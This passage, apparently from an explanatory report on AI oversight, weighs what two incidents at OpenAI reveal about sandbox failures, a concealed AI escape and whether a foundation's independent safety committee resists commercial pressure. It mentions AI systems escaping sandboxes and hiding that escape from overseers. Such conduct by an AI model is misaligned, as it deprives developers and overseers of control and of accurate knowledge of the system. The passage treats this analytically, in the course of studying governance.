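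Two incidents at one company can't establish how common these failures are. Other developers may have better sandboxes, or may not have searched their records as thoroughly. Both incidents became public because something went wrong, but a danger that an overseer stopped in time may never become public. Neither incident shows how well a design would work if a developer concealed an escape, or if an attack did its damage in an hour.

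They are also a poor test of whether independent members can resist commercial pressure, because stopping the hacking tests would have cost OpenAI so little. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost more, so that decision would be a better test. An investigator would need minutes from the foundation's safety committee that show what its members knew and whether any of them disagreed with the managers.
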